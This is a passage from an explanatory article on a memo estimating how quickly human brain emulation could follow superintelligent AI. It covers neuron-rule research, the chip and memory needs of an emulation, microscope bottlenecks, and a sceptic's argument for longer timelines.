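Zanichelli and colleagues suggest working out the rules in small animals and applying them to large ones. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish as it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain. With enough paired recordings and scans, a machine-learning system might learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Narrow AI might again be enough for the prediction, but somebody would have to collect the data first.

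The memo discusses growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring the result. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed. Each batch of neurons also needs one to three months to mature. AI could reduce the number of measurements by choosing the most informative ones, but it couldn't make the cells mature faster.

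The alternative is to simulate the molecules in a synapse and calculate the rules. Each simulated measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but a clever enough programmer could greatly reduce that cost, and simulated cells don't take months to mature. An AI with human-level or greater research ability could make the most difference at this step, because better ideas could replace laboratory work instead of only directing it. The simulations would still depend on measured properties of the molecules, and researchers would have to check the results against real brains.

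Researchers may need to work out the rules only once, but each new upload would require its own scan. According to the memo, most differences between people lie in their wiring, so the same rules might work for everyone with small adjustments for genes.

### Running the model needs chips, which AI companies are buying

The memo's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips for one human emulation is for chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, which AI companies use. A straightforward simulation would need far more, because it would update all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so the memo assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Memory then becomes the limit. Storing the state of every synapse takes about 3.5 million gigabytes, and each chip holds 80, so the emulation would need around 40,000 chips.

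The lower figures are based on the assumption that engineers could delete between half and 90% of the synapses, starting with the weakest, and still have the same person. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain simulation. Weak synapses might hold many of the faint memories that an upload would want to keep.

A 2024 experiment suggests the estimate is optimistic in other ways. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips. They used only about 600 synapses per neuron, compared with about 2,000 in the memo's calculation, and guessed the wiring from a coarse scan. The simulation still ran 120 times slower than a living brain, mainly because the chips spent so much time waiting for data from each other. The memo's estimate assumes that newer chips and much better software will make up the difference. Today's AI is already good at this kind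 of programming.

Chip supply shouldn't delay brain emulation. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. An emulation would use at most 0.1% of them and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The AI boom has therefore helped this step considerably by paying for hardware, however intelligent the resulting models turn out to be.

### Six months, or much longer

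The memo concludes that completing all the steps for a human emulation would take about six months after superintelligent AI arrives if everything went extremely well, and more realistically over a year. Some of the work has to happen in order, because researchers would learn little from testing on mice until they knew roughly how neurons change, and it would be reckless to destroy a person's brain before the method had worked on a mouse.

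The six-month figure is very hard to believe. To finish the scan in three months instead of a year, the project would need about 64,000 microscopes, and the world's manufacturers make a few hundred comparable ones a year. The AI would have to expand production enormously while still working out what the microscopes needed to detect. The memo also expects an emulation to run at no more than about five times human speed, so testing how one develops over a year of its own time would take at least two and a half months. It would take longer if the emulation went wrong and the team had to start again.

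Schons is much more doubtful that AI would speed up the whole process, because he doesn't think gains in some steps will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. For example, if AI made eight of ten equally long steps ten times as fast, the whole project would go less than four times as fast. Schons thinks that chemistry and physics determine the speed of the most important steps. He adds that much of the skill involved takes years of laboratory practice to learn, and that the equipment is expensive.

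He also warns that biologists might discover that a model needs hundreds of molecular labels, not a few. Expansion microscopy can show about four to six labels in one pass, so 200 labels would take about 40 passes and raise the memo's figure from 16,000 microscope-years to 640,000.

But physical limits constrain each experiment more than they constrain how many experiments a project needs or can run at once. A laboratory can't shorten a two-month test, but a better scientist might need three tests where others would need ten, which is why Amodei expects so much from AI in biology. The memo accepts that no intelligence can remove some delays, and it agrees with Schons's dates for a world without AGI. The memo and Schons differ mainly over how often things would go wrong and how much AI could do about it.

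Animal research so far supports Schons. Forty years after biologists published the worm's wiring diagram, they are still finding signals it doesn't show, and nothing suggests that human brains will surprise them less. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so progress has been slow partly because few people have tried. Several years seems a more reasonable guess than one, even with superintelligent AI and plenty of money. AI that only matched human researchers would probably take longer, though running it in large numbers could still save a great deal of time.

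The length of the delay affects how much today's research is worth. The memo estimates that everything the field does in the ten years before AGI would bring the first emulation forward by only about two months, because AI would quickly redo most of it. This estimate assumes that the AI could finish the remaining work in about a year and would need few slow animal experiments, which are the kind of work worth starting early.
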